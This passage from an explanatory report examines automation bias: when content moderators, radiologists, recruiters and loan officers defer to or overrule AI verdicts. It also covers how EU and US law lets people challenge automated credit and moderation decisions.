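Only the last group tests for commission errors, because a moderator who followed a wrong explanation in the second group would still reach the right verdict. The last group provided about 2,000 judgements per version, enough to detect a large effect but perhaps not a small one. Neither kind of explanation significantly changed the moderators' accuracy on the last group's posts or overall.

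This is encouraging, but the experiment could not show whether the moderators deferred to the flag itself. Nine in ten posts broke the rules in every version, so the moderators had good reason to expect a violation even without an explanation. The experiment also did not test omission errors, because the software never presented a harmful post as harmless.

Calabrese and colleagues were mainly interested in speed. The highlights saved 1.34 seconds per post, or 7.4%, while quoting the rule saved no time. In a survey afterwards, 80% of the moderators said they had looked at the quoted rule only when in doubt, and 12% had ignored it. Most had used the highlights consistently. Moderators who consult an explanation only when in doubt are unlikely to follow it on easy posts, but they may still defer on the hardest ones, and an average over all posts could hide this.

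Professionals also overrule AI in everyday work. *Hybrid Moderation in Practice* (Barnoy, 2026) examines ten real comments from AOL's news pages. An AI system had either published each comment and sent it to a moderator to check, or held it for a moderator's approval. The moderators blocked three of the seven comments the AI had published and published one of the three it had held. They disagreed with the AI on both examples of hate speech.

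The company that runs the comment system chose these comments as typical examples of different violations, so four out of ten is not a general override rate. It is also unclear whether the overrides corrected mistakes. When 863 registered users judged the same comments, they agreed with the AI on 65% of decisions and with the professionals on 54%. Feerst warns against treating such disagreements as a question of accuracy, because people would still disagree about what counts as hate speech even if the software worked perfectly.

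### Crowd workers and ordinary users

People without professional experience followed wrong advice more often. Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues (2026), in *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance*, asked 450 people in Germany to report illegal posts in a simulated social media feed and choose the law that each post broke. One group worked without AI, one saw a single AI suggestion with a reason, and one saw AI arguments for and against several laws. Each participant with AI received good advice on one illegal post and misleading advice on another.

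| Type of AI help | Right law after good advice | Right law after misleading advice |
|---|---|---|
| One suggestion with a reason | 86.7% | 46.0% |
| Arguments for and against several laws | 82.0% | 74.0% |

As in the BI-RADS experiment, the gap between the columns overstates the harm from bad advice. Comparing the two groups is more informative, because the misleading advice favoured the same wrong law in both. A single suggestion was most harmful when it named a law closely related to the right one. Participants were better at rejecting suggestions unrelated to the post.

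In an older experiment, a language model's arguments also misled crowd workers. For *Evaluating GPT-3 Generated Explanations for Hateful Content Moderation*, Wang, Hee and colleagues (2023) had GPT-3 write one argument that a tweet was hateful and another that it was not, for each of 100 tweets. They recruited 2,400 people to judge the tweets with or without these arguments. The arguments could lead people to misjudge about 20% of the tweets, and showing both sides together reduced these errors.

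False accusations were more convincing than false excuses. On a scale from 1 to 5, people gave GPT-3's simplest arguments these average scores for persuasiveness:

| Tweet | Argument that it was hateful | Argument that it was not hateful |
|---|---|---|
| Hateful | 3.60 | 2.33 |
| Not hateful | 3.37 | 3.03 |

For harmless tweets, the wrong argument scored higher than the right one. If moderators reacted the same way, a language model that explained its flags would cause more wrongful removals than wrongful clearances. GPT-3 is much weaker than current models, which may make fewer mistakes but also give more persuasive explanations for them.

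AI advice can also reduce people's own biases. In *Power Echoes* (Li, Tu and colleagues, 2026), 50 participants judged real disputes between customers and businesses on a Chinese review platform. Without help, they tended to favour the business, the more powerful side. Suggestions labelled as AI reduced most of these biases, though they strengthened one and introduced another. The researchers wrote the suggestions from real moderators' judgements to make them good, so the experiment does not show what bad advice would do.

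The two groups differed in their tasks as well as their experience, so experience may not be what protected the professional moderators. Snapchat's moderators answered a yes-or-no question about policies they knew well, while the German participants had to choose between unfamiliar laws. Professionals might be easier to mislead when a policy is new or a post depends on another country's politics.

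### Choosing in advance where to trust the model

In an earlier study, *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation*, Lai, Carton and colleagues (2022) asked 240 crowd workers to decide in advance where a model was reliable, rather than accept or reject each verdict. The workers searched a collection of comments for a keyword, and most could see which results the model had labelled toxic. If the model's verdicts looked right, they added the keyword to a list. The model would then act only on comments containing a listed word, and the platform could send the rest to moderators or another model.

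Even these inexperienced workers made the model more precise, meaning a larger share of the comments it flagged were toxic. On comments similar to the model's training data, the workers and model together did better than either the model alone or keyword rules that flagged every match. On Reddit comments, which differed from the training data, they did better than the model alone but did not beat the keyword rules.

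Conditional delegation moves the risk of overreliance from single posts to whole groups of posts. Someone who trusts the model too much on one keyword lets it repeat a mistake on every comment with that word, and nobody reads those comments individually. People can also reject a model altogether. Lai and colleagues mention that they once let a version of their model report comments on a Reddit forum, and the forum's volunteer moderators asked them to shut it down because it raised too many false alarms.

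### Two reviewers and a wampum belt

In August 2021, an Indigenous artist in North America posted a picture of a wampum belt on Facebook. Wampum belts are woven from shells and record stories and agreements. This one was about the discovery of unmarked graves at a former residential school for Indigenous children in Canada. The artist called it "Kill the Indian/ Save the Man" and explained in the post that its sole purpose was to raise awareness of what had happened. The Oversight Board's decision gives the sequence of events:

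| When | Who or what | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| The day after the post | Meta's software | Flagged the post as possible hate speech, although no user had reported it |
| The same day | First reviewer | Judged that it broke the rules and removed it |
| After the artist appealed | Second reviewer | Confirmed the removal |
| 27 August | Meta | Restored the post after the Board selected the case |
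| 30 September | Meta | Told the artist that the post was back |

Both reviewers could see evidence that the flag was wrong. Facebook's rules allowed posts that quote hateful language to condemn it, and the artist's text made that purpose clear. Both decisions look like commission errors, but Meta could not explain why either reviewer got it wrong. They may have deferred to the flag, or they may have been misled by the phrase in the title, which apparently also triggered the flag.

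Reviewers also repeat mistakes when no classifier is involved. In the Oversight Board's *Reporting on Somaliland Current Affairs* (2025), two users had reported a journalist's Facebook page, and one reviewer wrongly took down the page and four of its posts. Six reviewers, including the original one, then handled the appeals over the posts, and all four removals stood. Meta attributed the errors on appeal to fatigue and to a tool that automatically acted on cases reviewers left open. Some of the recorded confirmations may therefore not have been human decisions.

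After the wampum belt case, the Oversight Board asked Meta to study whether reviewers do better when they know they are giving a second opinion. Meta replied that it had already researched this and described a 2018 experiment in which reviewers knew that someone had judged the post before. Meta reported that only 2% of the comments users added to their appeals supported a reversal. That figure concerns the users' comments, so it does not show whether knowing about the earlier review made the reviewers more accurate.

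### Why a reversal rate is not an error rate

Platforms' published figures on automation are hard to compare. In 2021, Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told Congress that AI did more than 95% of the company's hate speech removals, according to Feerst. *HateBuffer* cites a 2024 report by X, formerly Twitter, in which automation handled 0.25% of the posts flagged for hate speech and people reviewed the vast majority. Zuckerberg's figure is a share of removed posts, while X's is a share of flagged posts, including those that stayed up.

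Neither figure measures deference. Large platforms also report their reasons for removing content to the EU's transparency database and state whether they used automation. But those entries cannot show whether a moderator who confirmed a flag would have reached the same verdict without the flag.

Appeals are an imperfect measure of mistakes because many users never appeal and reviewers can get appeals wrong. Suppose a platform removes 10,000 posts, 1,000 of them wrongly. Of the 600 users who appeal, 400 have a valid complaint, and reviewers correctly reject the other 200 appeals. The table shows what happens if reviewers are more or less willing to overturn the original decision.

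| Valid appeals that succeed | Reversal rate among appeals | Actual error rate of removals |
|---|---|---|
| 300 of 400 | 50% | 10% |
| 100 of 400 | 17% | 10% |

In the second row, the reviewers defer more to the original decision, which lowers the reversal rate and makes the platform look more accurate. In the Somaliland case, every removal was wrong, but no appeal over the four posts succeeded until the Oversight Board took up the case.

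Automated rankings also influence which appeals succeed. Meta never gave the appeal over the Somaliland page itself enough priority for a person to review it. In another case, a wrongly removed post needed an Urdu-speaking reviewer, but the Oversight Board reports that its automated priority score was too low for it to reach one of the few available.

A platform can estimate its error rate by having experts review a random sample of decisions without seeing the original verdicts. The Oversight Board has urged Meta to keep auditing a representative sample of its automated removals. Meta says it does so, but it had not published evidence of this at the time of the Board's decision. By May 2026, Meta had launched a first version of a system to measure the precision of its enforcement and the effectiveness of its reviewers, but had not shared the results with the Board.

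### How accepted verdicts become training labels

Platforms reuse moderators' decisions, most simply through a bank of forbidden images, so a single act of deference can affect later posts. Popular Science's *Facebook’s automated image removal system is flawed, says Oversight Board* describes how Meta wrongly added a cartoon to such a bank, and its software then removed copies of the image across the platform. Of the 215 users who appealed, 98% won, yet Meta left the cartoon in the bank until the case reached the Oversight Board.

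Training a classifier on past decisions spreads mistakes less visibly. Meta trains its classifiers on posts that users have reported and people have labelled, according to the Oversight Board's *Stop "Algospeak" Including Emojis Used for Hate Speech*. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags 100 posts that quote a slur to condemn it. Moderators would clear 80 of them if they did not see the flag, but only 50 if they did. The platform would then store 50 of these posts as examples of hate speech instead of 20. The next classifier would learn from those labels and flag more posts of the same kind, so moderators would have more wrong flags to reject.

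The mistakes also make the classifier look better if the platform tests it against those labels. GPT-4's scores rose for this reason in the labelling experiment described earlier.

Asking several people to review each post may not solve this. In the same experiment, Schroeder and colleagues found that when people worked without help, only 8% of the labels GPT-4 would have suggested were chosen by all five annotators. The figure was 38% when the screen highlighted the suggestions in advance. Anyone who saw only the results might take this agreement as a sign that the labels were reliable. Meta's *H1 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* mentions further investment in Dynamic Multi Review, which sends a case to several reviewers to find a majority. If they all see the same flag, they may make some of the same mistakes, as could two radiologists who see the same AI output.

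Reviewers do not record why they clear a post, which makes wrong labels harder to find. Meta said that, as a result, it had no easily identifiable sample of posts that quote hate speech for a permitted purpose. It would need experts to label a new sample before it could test how well its software and reviewers handle such posts.

Omission errors can perpetuate themselves too. If the classifier gives a new form of abuse a low score and nobody reports it, no moderator labels it and the next classifier has no examples to learn from. This is a version of the selective labels problem, since the platform learns only about the posts that someone reviewed. Users who spread hate exploit such gaps by replacing words with emojis. In the Oversight Board's cases about emojis, the classifiers identified the posts but took no action, and human reviewers also failed to assess them correctly. The Board recommended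 that Meta audit its training data and regularly add new examples.

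## Why do people defer, and why do they sometimes refuse?

Meta could not explain why two reviewers wrongly confirmed the flag on the wampum belt post. Hospital and bank records rarely show the reason for a decision either. Most of the evidence on motives therefore comes from experiments that change a single condition, such as how long people have to decide or where they are told the advice came from.

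### Combining two opinions about one image

People can misuse a machine's advice because they combine it badly with what they already know. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* by having 227 professional radiologists read chest X-rays and estimate the probability of each abnormality. The researchers varied whether the radiologists saw an AI's probabilities, the patient's clinical history, both or neither. The reference standard was the average opinion of five experienced chest specialists.

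The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Seeing its output reduced the average gap between their probabilities and the AI's by 18%, but didn't improve their accuracy on average. Seeing the clinical history, which the AI didn't have, reduced their average error by 4%.

The average effect was flat because gains and losses of similar size cancelled out. Radiologists did better with the AI when it gave an abnormality a low probability, and worse when the probability was in the middle of the range. Those who had been unsure on their own also did better with the AI, while those who had been confident that the patient was healthy did worse.

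To explain this pattern, Agarwal and colleagues compared the radiologists with a perfectly rational reader, using this model:

log of final odds = *b* × log of the AI's likelihood ratio + *d* × log of the odds from the radiologist's own reading

A rational reader would give their own reading and the AI's verdict a weight of 1 each, counting only the evidence that the AI adds to their own reading. The radiologists gave their own reading a weight of 0.88 and the AI's verdict 0.26. They also behaved as if the AI's verdict were independent of theirs, although both came from the same X-ray, so they counted the shared evidence twice.

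These two mistakes have opposite effects. Suppose a radiologist puts the odds of an abnormality at 1 to 1. The AI then gives a result that is nine times as common in patients with the abnormality as in those without it. But much of that evidence comes from a grey patch that the radiologist has already taken into account. Among patients this radiologist is undecided about, the result is only twice as common when the abnormality is present, so the correct odds are 2 to 1. Because the model adds logarithms, the weight of 0.26 becomes an exponent.

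| How the radiologist uses the AI's result | Final odds | Probability of the abnormality |
|---|---|---|
| Correctly | 2 | 67% |
| Counts the shared evidence twice | 9 | 90% |
| Gives the AI too little weight | 2^0.26 = 1.2 | 54% |
| Makes both mistakes | 9^0.26 = 1.8 | 64% |

Here the two mistakes nearly cancel out, but in other cases they can't. Suppose 10% of patients have the abnormality and the AI puts this patient's chance at 30%. Taken alone, the AI's estimate multiplies the odds of the abnormality by about 3.9. But a radiologist who saw a suspicious patch and estimated 50% should perhaps find 30% reassuring, because the AI assessed the same patch and gave a lower probability. If the correct response is to halve the odds, the probability should fall to 33%. A radiologist who makes both mistakes multiplies the odds by 3.9^0.26, or about 1.4, and ends up at 59%. Giving the AI little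 weight makes the error smaller, but the radiologist still moves in the wrong direction. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that treating the AI as independent reversed the direction of its evidence in 22.5% of assessments, and the radiologists' accuracy fell in those cases.

A machine can mislead people who, on average, trust it too little. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that most cases should go either to the AI alone or to a radiologist who doesn't see its output, unless radiologists learn to combine that output with their own assessment better.

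The weights describe a typical radiologist, but 48% of the radiologists improved with the AI. The AI displayed a probability for every patient. A mammogram with no marks gives a reader much less information, so the same weights may not apply there.

### Why check a machine that is usually right?

Checking a machine's verdict takes effort, and that effort is less likely to be worthwhile when the machine makes few mistakes. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua models this as a choice between following the machine and making the effort to find the right answer. In the model, people check only when they doubt the machine enough to justify the effort.

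Suppose a recruiter has 200 applications and considers ten checks as much trouble as one wrong decision. If a weak AI's verdicts are each at most 85% likely to be right, the recruiter checks every application and gets all 200 right. A better AI's verdicts are 95% likely to be right on 100 of the applications, so the recruiter accepts those without checking and gets five wrong. The recruiter is still better off, because avoiding 100 checks is worth ten correct decisions to them. The employer, who wanted accuracy, is worse off for having bought the better AI.

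In the model, checking always reveals the right answer, so distrusting the machine can never make a decision worse. But a real person who checks carefully may still replace a correct recommendation with a wrong one.

Dell'Acqua then ran an experiment with 181 professional recruiters, who judged whether job applicants were good enough at mathematics to deserve an interview. The applications came from an international survey that had tested people's mathematical skills, so the right answers were known. Dell'Acqua randomly assigned each recruiter either no AI or an AI of a certain quality, and told those with an AI how accurate it was. The recruiters practised on 12 applications with feedback and then judged 32 more without feedback. The figures below combine the average for recruiters without AI with the estimated effect of each AI.

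| AI's accuracy | Recruiters' accuracy | Seconds per application |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 72% | 20 |
| 75% | 75% | 30 |
| 85% | 74% | 19 |
| Over 99% | 85% | 19 |

Recruiters clearly spent more time on each application with the 75% AI than with the 85% AI, but it is doubtful that they also made better decisions. The difference in correct decisions could easily be due to chance, and the weaker AI had only a borderline advantage on a second measure that also took the recruiters' confidence into account.

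The title also overstates how inattentive the recruiters became. Those with the 85% AI spent about as long on an application as those with no AI, so the main change was that recruiters with the weaker AI slowed down. Those with the better AI may have put in too little effort, but they also lost accuracy by rejecting about a quarter of its recommendations. Had they accepted all of them, they would have been right 85% of the time instead of 74%.

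Other evidence on effort is mixed. The NHS mammography readers fixated slightly less often when the software had missed a cancer, while the Colombian loan committees spent longer on applications when they had a score. The radiologists in Agarwal and colleagues' study took 4% longer with the AI, and offering some of them a bonus for accuracy made no significant difference to the results. Less effort may explain some harmful deference, but people don't always put in less effort when they have a machine's help.

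### Ten seconds per image

Time pressure could increase deference by leaving people less time to check. Rosbach and colleagues tested this by giving their 28 pathology experts a ten-second countdown on half of the tissue images.

| | No countdown | Countdown |
|---|---|---|
| Negative consultations | 19 of 280 | 19 of 280 |
| Average error in those cases, in percentage points | 19.4 | 27.8 |
| Average reliance on the AI (0 = ignored, 1 = fully adopted) | 0.48 | 0.54 |

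When experts abandoned correct judgements, they ended up further from the truth with the countdown than without it, though they didn't abandon them more often. The evidence for these larger errors is weak because there were only 19 cases in each group. There is better evidence that the countdown increased reliance on the AI, but the increase was small. An expert who would estimate 20% alone and sees the AI suggest 40% would settle on about 29.6% without the countdown and 30.8% with it.

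Rosbach and colleagues call this pull towards the AI's number anchoring. But moving towards advice is not necessarily a mistake. They cite research suggesting that a rational person should move about halfway towards good, independent advice, which is close to what the experts did on average. A stronger sign of bias is that the experts also moved towards the AI's estimates, though less, when these were worse than their own.

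Hurrying may have increased the experts' error less when they had the AI. The countdown raised their average error from 13.6 to 15.3 percentage points when they worked alone, and from 11.7 to 12.2 with the AI. The difference between these increases was not statistically significant.

The experts also felt more confident with the AI's help, and those who were more confident in an assisted estimate had usually moved it further towards the AI's number. Confidence may make people less careful about advice, or adopting a precise number may make them feel confident.

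A countdown does not reproduce the pressure of a long shift well. Pathologists usually feel pressure from the number of cases waiting, and can spend longer on a difficult one if they hurry through others. The Chinese loan officers did worse in busy hours and around public holidays, but we can't tell from those data whether they were deferring more. Rosbach and colleagues also note that time pressure increased reliance on automation in some earlier experiments and reduced it in others.

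### Does it matter that the advice comes from a machine?

If people defer because they think computers are objective, they should be more willing to reject the same advice when they think it comes from a person. In *Do as AI say* (2021), Gaube, Suresh and colleagues gave 138 radiologists and 127 doctors in internal and emergency medicine eight chest X-rays with written advice. Human experts wrote all the advice, but half the doctors believed it came from an AI and the other half believed it came from an experienced radiologist. The advice was accurate in six cases and wrong in two.

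Radiologists and other doctors both made far more mistakes after wrong advice, however it was labelled. About 28% of the radiologists and 42% of the other doctors gave a wrong diagnosis in both of the cases that came with wrong advice. The radiologists rated advice lower in quality when it was labelled as coming from AI, but they were no less likely to be misled by it. People's stated trust in AI may therefore be a poor guide to whether they will follow its advice.

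Every doctor received advice, so the experiment cannot show how many of these mistakes the advice caused. It does suggest that some apparent automation bias is a more general tendency to accept a plausible answer, whether it comes from a person or a machine. A radiologist who reads a colleague's report before looking at the scan could be misled in much the same way.

People and machines differ in more than their labels. In the double-reading mammography experiment, second readers corrected a real AI's errors more often than a human first reader's, but the AI and the human readers made different mistakes. Gaube and colleagues presented the same written advice under both labels. A colleague can also explain a doubt or answer a question, which the written advice didn't allow under either label.

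### Who gets blamed for disagreeing?

People may follow advice they doubt because they would be blamed for rejecting it. Michael Bernstein, Grayson Baird and colleagues asked 1,334 American adults to act as jurors in a hypothetical case against a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed or a lung cancer. The jurors were harsher when an AI had found what the radiologist missed, according to AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?*. AZmed's *AI radiology reduces errors and transparency reduces lawsuits*, a blog post from a company that sells such software, gives the share of jurors who held the radiologist liable:

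| What the AI did | Missed brain bleed | Missed lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged the abnormality | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| Missed it too | 50.0% | 63.5% |

Telling the jurors how often the AI was wrong made them more lenient. When they learned that half of the AI's alarms were false, the share who blamed the radiologist for dismissing a correct alarm about a brain bleed fell from 72.9% to 48.8%. When the AI had also missed the bleed, telling jurors how often its all-clears were wrong reduced the share from half to a third, according to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025).

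The jurors' verdicts give a radiologist a selfish reason to act on a flag that looks false. If the radiologist correctly dismisses it, nobody is likely to notice, but if the patient turns out to be ill, the flag becomes evidence of negligence. Acting on a false flag means extra tests for a healthy patient, which is less likely to lead to a lawsuit. Agreeing with the AI is also safer when it finds nothing, because jurors are more forgiving if both missed the same abnormality. But half the jurors still blamed the radiologist for missing the bleed, so a radiologist worried only about lawsuits would report anything that either the radiologist or the AI found suspicious. Fear of blame should therefore cause more commission errors than omission errors.

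How a radiologist uses the AI also affects how jurors judge the same mistake. In *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, Bernstein's team told 282 people about a radiologist who missed a brain bleed that the AI had flagged. Nearly 75% blamed the radiologist when the radiologist had read the scan once, with the AI's result already available, compared with 53% when the radiologist had read it first alone and then again with the AI. The patient suffered the same harm in both versions, so the extra reading protected only the radiologist. Bernstein told AJMC (2026) that each practice would have to weigh this protection against the extra time.

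Jurors in these experiments read a short description and decided alone, without the expert witnesses and deliberation of a real trial. Bernstein also warns that views of AI and liability are changing quickly (*How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, Penn State Health News, 2026).

A larger gap in the evidence is that none of these experiments tested whether radiologists respond to the risk of blame. In the German and Scottish screening studies, readers often rejected the AI's flags. Agarwal and colleagues considered whether fear of liability makes radiologists raise their estimates after seeing AI output but never lower them. They found that radiologists did lower them when the AI was confident that an abnormality was absent, but those radiologists were reading old cases, so no patient could sue them.

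### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a related problem the "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that in an automated system, the nearest person can take the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent, which protects the system and the organisations behind it. Elish developed the idea from accidents such as the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979 and the crash of Air France Flight 447 in 2009.

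The idea fits a moderator who has 18 seconds to judge a post, or a loan officer who has to answer for a refusal that the bank's rules made hard to reverse, better than it fits the radiologist who dismisses a correct flag. The moderator and the loan officer formally made the decisions, but someone else chose the software, the threshold and the time available. In the radiologist's case, the AI worked and the person made the mistake.

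Elish's argument is about how people assign blame after a failure, so any link to deference is an inference. Someone who expects to be blamed whatever happens has a reason to check carefully if they have the time and authority to act on what they find. If they don't, following the machine at least gives them an excuse.

### Why people refuse good advice

Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey named algorithm aversion in a 2015 paper. They asked people to make forecasts, such as how well business students would do, and to choose whether their pay would depend on an algorithm's forecasts or a person's. Participants who had watched the algorithm make forecasts, and so had seen some of its mistakes, were less likely to choose it, even when they had seen it do better than the person. Roy, Rashid and Mia (2026), in *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified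 Findings*, cite a finding by Madhavan and Wiegmann that people penalised machines more heavily than human experts for the same error rate.

Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore found the opposite tendency in 2019 and called it algorithm appreciation. People in their experiments gave advice more weight when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person. Rosbach and colleagues report that Logg's participants moved about 45% of the way towards an algorithm's estimate, compared with around 30% in research on advice generally. Gaube and colleagues note that this preference was weaker among people with expertise in the subject.

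The two findings are compatible because the experiments tested different decisions. Dietvorst's participants had seen the algorithm fail and had to choose between it and a person. Logg's participants usually had no feedback on its mistakes and could combine its advice with their own opinion. Someone might well move 45% of the way towards an algorithm's estimate and still refuse to let it decide alone.

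Rejecting good advice also doesn't prove aversion to AI. The radiologists studied by Agarwal and colleagues gave the AI far too little weight, but only 16% of those who answered a survey afterwards thought it was inaccurate. Many may have been too sure of their own readings, just as people often discount advice from other people.

If visible mistakes cause aversion, the effect should depend on which mistakes people see. A radiologist sees the software's false marks every day, but may learn years later, or never, about a tumour it failed to mark. A moderator sees the harmless posts in the queue but not the abusive ones the classifier missed. People might therefore learn to distrust flags without becoming more suspicious when the machine flags nothing. This would help explain why the NHS readers missed so many unmarked cancers and why the second readers of mammograms dismissed some of the AI's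 correct marks. None of the experiments discussed here tested this explanation directly.

### When each tendency prevails

The table marks a condition as tested only if researchers changed it and measured what people did. Most of the evidence comes from a single task, so even a tested effect may not carry over to another job.

| Condition | Likely tendency | Tested or inferred? |
|---|---|---|
| Little time for each case | Somewhat more deference | Tested on pathology experts, though earlier experiments on other tasks conflict |
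| A highly accurate machine and costly checks | Less checking | Partly tested. Recruiters spent less time with the 85% AI than with the 75% AI, but the effect on their decisions is unclear |
| Procedures that make disagreement difficult | More deference | Tested on trade creditors, who departed from the model more often once they had a slider |
| Blame for dismissing a correct flag | More deference to flags | Inferred. Researchers tested jurors' verdicts, but not how radiologists respond to them |
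| Having seen the machine's mistakes | More refusal | Tested on forecasts, but only inferred for radiology, credit and moderation |
| Confidence in one's own first judgement | More refusal | Inferred from a correlation among pathology experts |
| More professional experience | More refusal, of both good and bad advice | Inferred from comparisons between more and less experienced people |

Refusing a machine's advice more often isn't always an improvement. In Dell'Acqua's study, the more experienced recruiters seemed to gain most from the AI that was 75% accurate, but they gained less than their inexperienced colleagues from the AI that was almost never wrong, because they were more inclined to trust their own judgement over its advice.

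## Can the person affected still challenge the decision?

Deference to machine verdicts can undermine each of the things people need to challenge a refused loan, a removed post or a scan reported as clear. They need to know that a machine was involved and why the decision was made. They also need a reviewer who can change the decision and will consider new information, such as a missing document. If the reviewer upholds the decision, only a record of the reviewer's own reasoning can show that they did more than repeat the machine's verdict.

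| What a challenge needs | How deference can undermine it |
|---|---|
| Knowledge that a machine was involved | The organisation presents the decision as an employee's, because an employee confirmed it |
| Reasons | The employee has no reasons beyond the machine's |
| A reviewer with authority | The reviewer may overrule the machine but treats its verdict as settled |
| Fresh information | The reviewer reads new documents with the old score in mind |
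| A record of independent judgement | The file shows that somebody agreed, but not what they would have decided alone |

Automation bias weakens an appeal most clearly when the person handling it sees the same score as the first decision-maker. Suppose a credit model wrongly refuses 100 people who would have repaid. An officer who read their files without the score would reverse 60 of the refusals, but the bank's officer sees the score and reverses only 30. The other 70 then appeal to a second officer, who also sees the score.

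| What the second officer sees | Refusals reversed on appeal | Wrongful refusals left |
|---|---|---|
| The file without the score | 42 of 70 | 28 |
| The file and the score, with errors independent of the first officer's | 21 of 70 | 49 |
| The file and the score, with the same errors as the first officer | 0 of 70 | 70 |

In the last row, the bank can truthfully tell all 70 applicants that two people have examined their case. But hiding the score doesn't help if the file lacks the decisive fact. The German applicant with a severance payment, for example, needed someone to accept information that the form had no room for.

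### When a credit score is itself a decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. An organisation may make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract, a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. If the organisation relies on a contract or consent, the person can demand human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision.

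The word "solely" seems to exclude any refusal that a loan officer signs. The Court of Justice of the European Union, the EU's highest court, dealt with part of this problem in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a case about the German credit bureau Schufa. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information from Schufa. She asked the bureau to give her its data on her and to delete entries she considered wrong. Schufa told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the individual factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that its customers made the actual decisions.

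The Court rejected that argument because it might have left the woman with nobody to question. The bureau would have had no duty to explain an automated decision it had supposedly not made, and the lender could not have explained a score that somebody else had calculated. The Court therefore treated the score itself as the decision. It held that a bureau engages in automated decision-making when it automatically calculates how likely a person is to meet payment commitments, and a third party "draws strongly" on the result to establish, carry out or end a contract with that person. Such scoring is prohibited unless an exception applies, even if the person affected does not invoke the prohibition.

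The Court relied on the German court's finding that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. Verfassungsblog (2023), a site for legal commentary, emphasises that the score counted as a decision because of this factual finding. A bureau whose customers often lend to people with low scores could therefore argue that the ruling doesn't cover it.

Other commentators read the judgment more broadly. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* stresses that banks were following the scores in almost all their credit decisions, even if people took part. But the Court classified only the bureau's score and did not decide whether a bank's refusal is automated when an employee has confirmed it.

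The Court's test also does not measure deference. Suppose a bank refuses 970 of 1,000 applicants with low scores. Its officers may have accepted the scores without thinking, or they may have studied each file and agreed. The score is equally decisive either way, which is what mattered to the Court. The difference matters for an appeal, because only in the second case has anyone considered the applicant's circumstances.

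The case is harder when a lender calculates its own scores and has an employee confirm them. The Court was worried about a gap in protection when one company calculates the score and another makes the decision, but here one company does both. If the employee's confirmation counts as a genuine human decision, the applicant loses the safeguards in Article 22 and could have fewer rights than after a fully automated refusal, even if the review changes nothing in practice.

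Even a successful legal challenge can take years. The woman complained to the data protection authority in October 2018, and it rejected her complaint in June 2020. The CJEU ruled in December 2023, but left the German court to check whether German law validly authorised this kind of scoring.

The European Commission has since proposed changing the article. EDRi (2026), a digital rights campaign group, objected that under the proposal the article would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions. A later draft by the member states dropped the change, according to EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus*.

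### What counts as an explanation?

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, the CJEU considered the quality of explanations. According to the court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet found her credit standing insufficient. When she asked how this had happened, the information she received suggested that her credit standing was very good.

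An expert appointed by the Austrian court thought the woman affected needed the data used about her, the mathematical formula, the value assigned to her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted her to have a list of scores the company had calculated with the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check this information.

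The CJEU held that people subject to an automated decision can demand an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to their data. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, so neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. The Court suggested that it could be enough to tell people how far different data would have changed the result. For example, a credit bureau might tell an applicant that she would have passed with one fewer unpaid bill.

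An explanation like this helps an applicant contest a refusal. For example, if the unpaid bill belongs to someone else with the same name, the applicant knows which entry to correct. The Court also said that if the Austrian court confirmed that the result Dun & Bradstreet gave the customer differed from the one behind the refusal, the company would have to explain why.

Companies cannot refuse access just by citing trade secrets. They must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the applicant may see. The Court rejected an Austrian rule that generally denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret.

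The explanation that applicants receive under the ruling covers how the software reached the score, but not why an employee agreed with it. The ruling also concerns automated decisions under Article 22, so a lender might try to avoid the duty to explain by arguing that an employee confirmed the score.

### Reasons without an appeal in the United States

Under the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that refuses an application must give the applicant the specific reasons or tell them that they can ask for them, whether a person or a machine made the decision. A lender cannot satisfy Regulation B, which implements the Act, by saying only that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score.

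The official commentary on Regulation B sets out how a lender that combines a score with human judgement must explain a refusal. If the score alone led to the refusal, the reasons must come from the factors in the score. If the applicant passed the scoring stage and an officer then refused the loan, the reasons must come from the officer's assessment. If the score fell in a band that required human review, the lender must draw on both.

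The reasons therefore depend on who really decided, which deference can obscure. Suppose an application falls in the middle band, and the officer refuses it only because the score looks rather low. The lender should also give reasons from the officer's assessment, but the officer made no separate assessment. The lender could honestly add little to the score's factors, but might mislead the applicant by presenting them as the officer's own conclusions.

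The reasons can also be brief. A lender may write "length of residence" without explaining how it counted against the applicant, which is less helpful than the kind of explanation the CJEU suggested. The Act gives a refused applicant no right to have another person reconsider the decision. If the refusal was based on a credit report, the separate Fair Credit Reporting Act lets the applicant obtain the report and dispute mistakes in it.

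In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the main federal regulator for consumer lending, said that lenders using complex algorithms still had to give specific reasons. The Bureau can withdraw that statement, but the duty is in the Act, so only Congress can repeal it. The banking agencies' April 2026 guidance on models covers how banks manage risk and gives applicants no right of appeal.

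### The AI Act: duties that mostly lie ahead

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires suppliers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to remain aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name, and to disregard or reverse the system's output.

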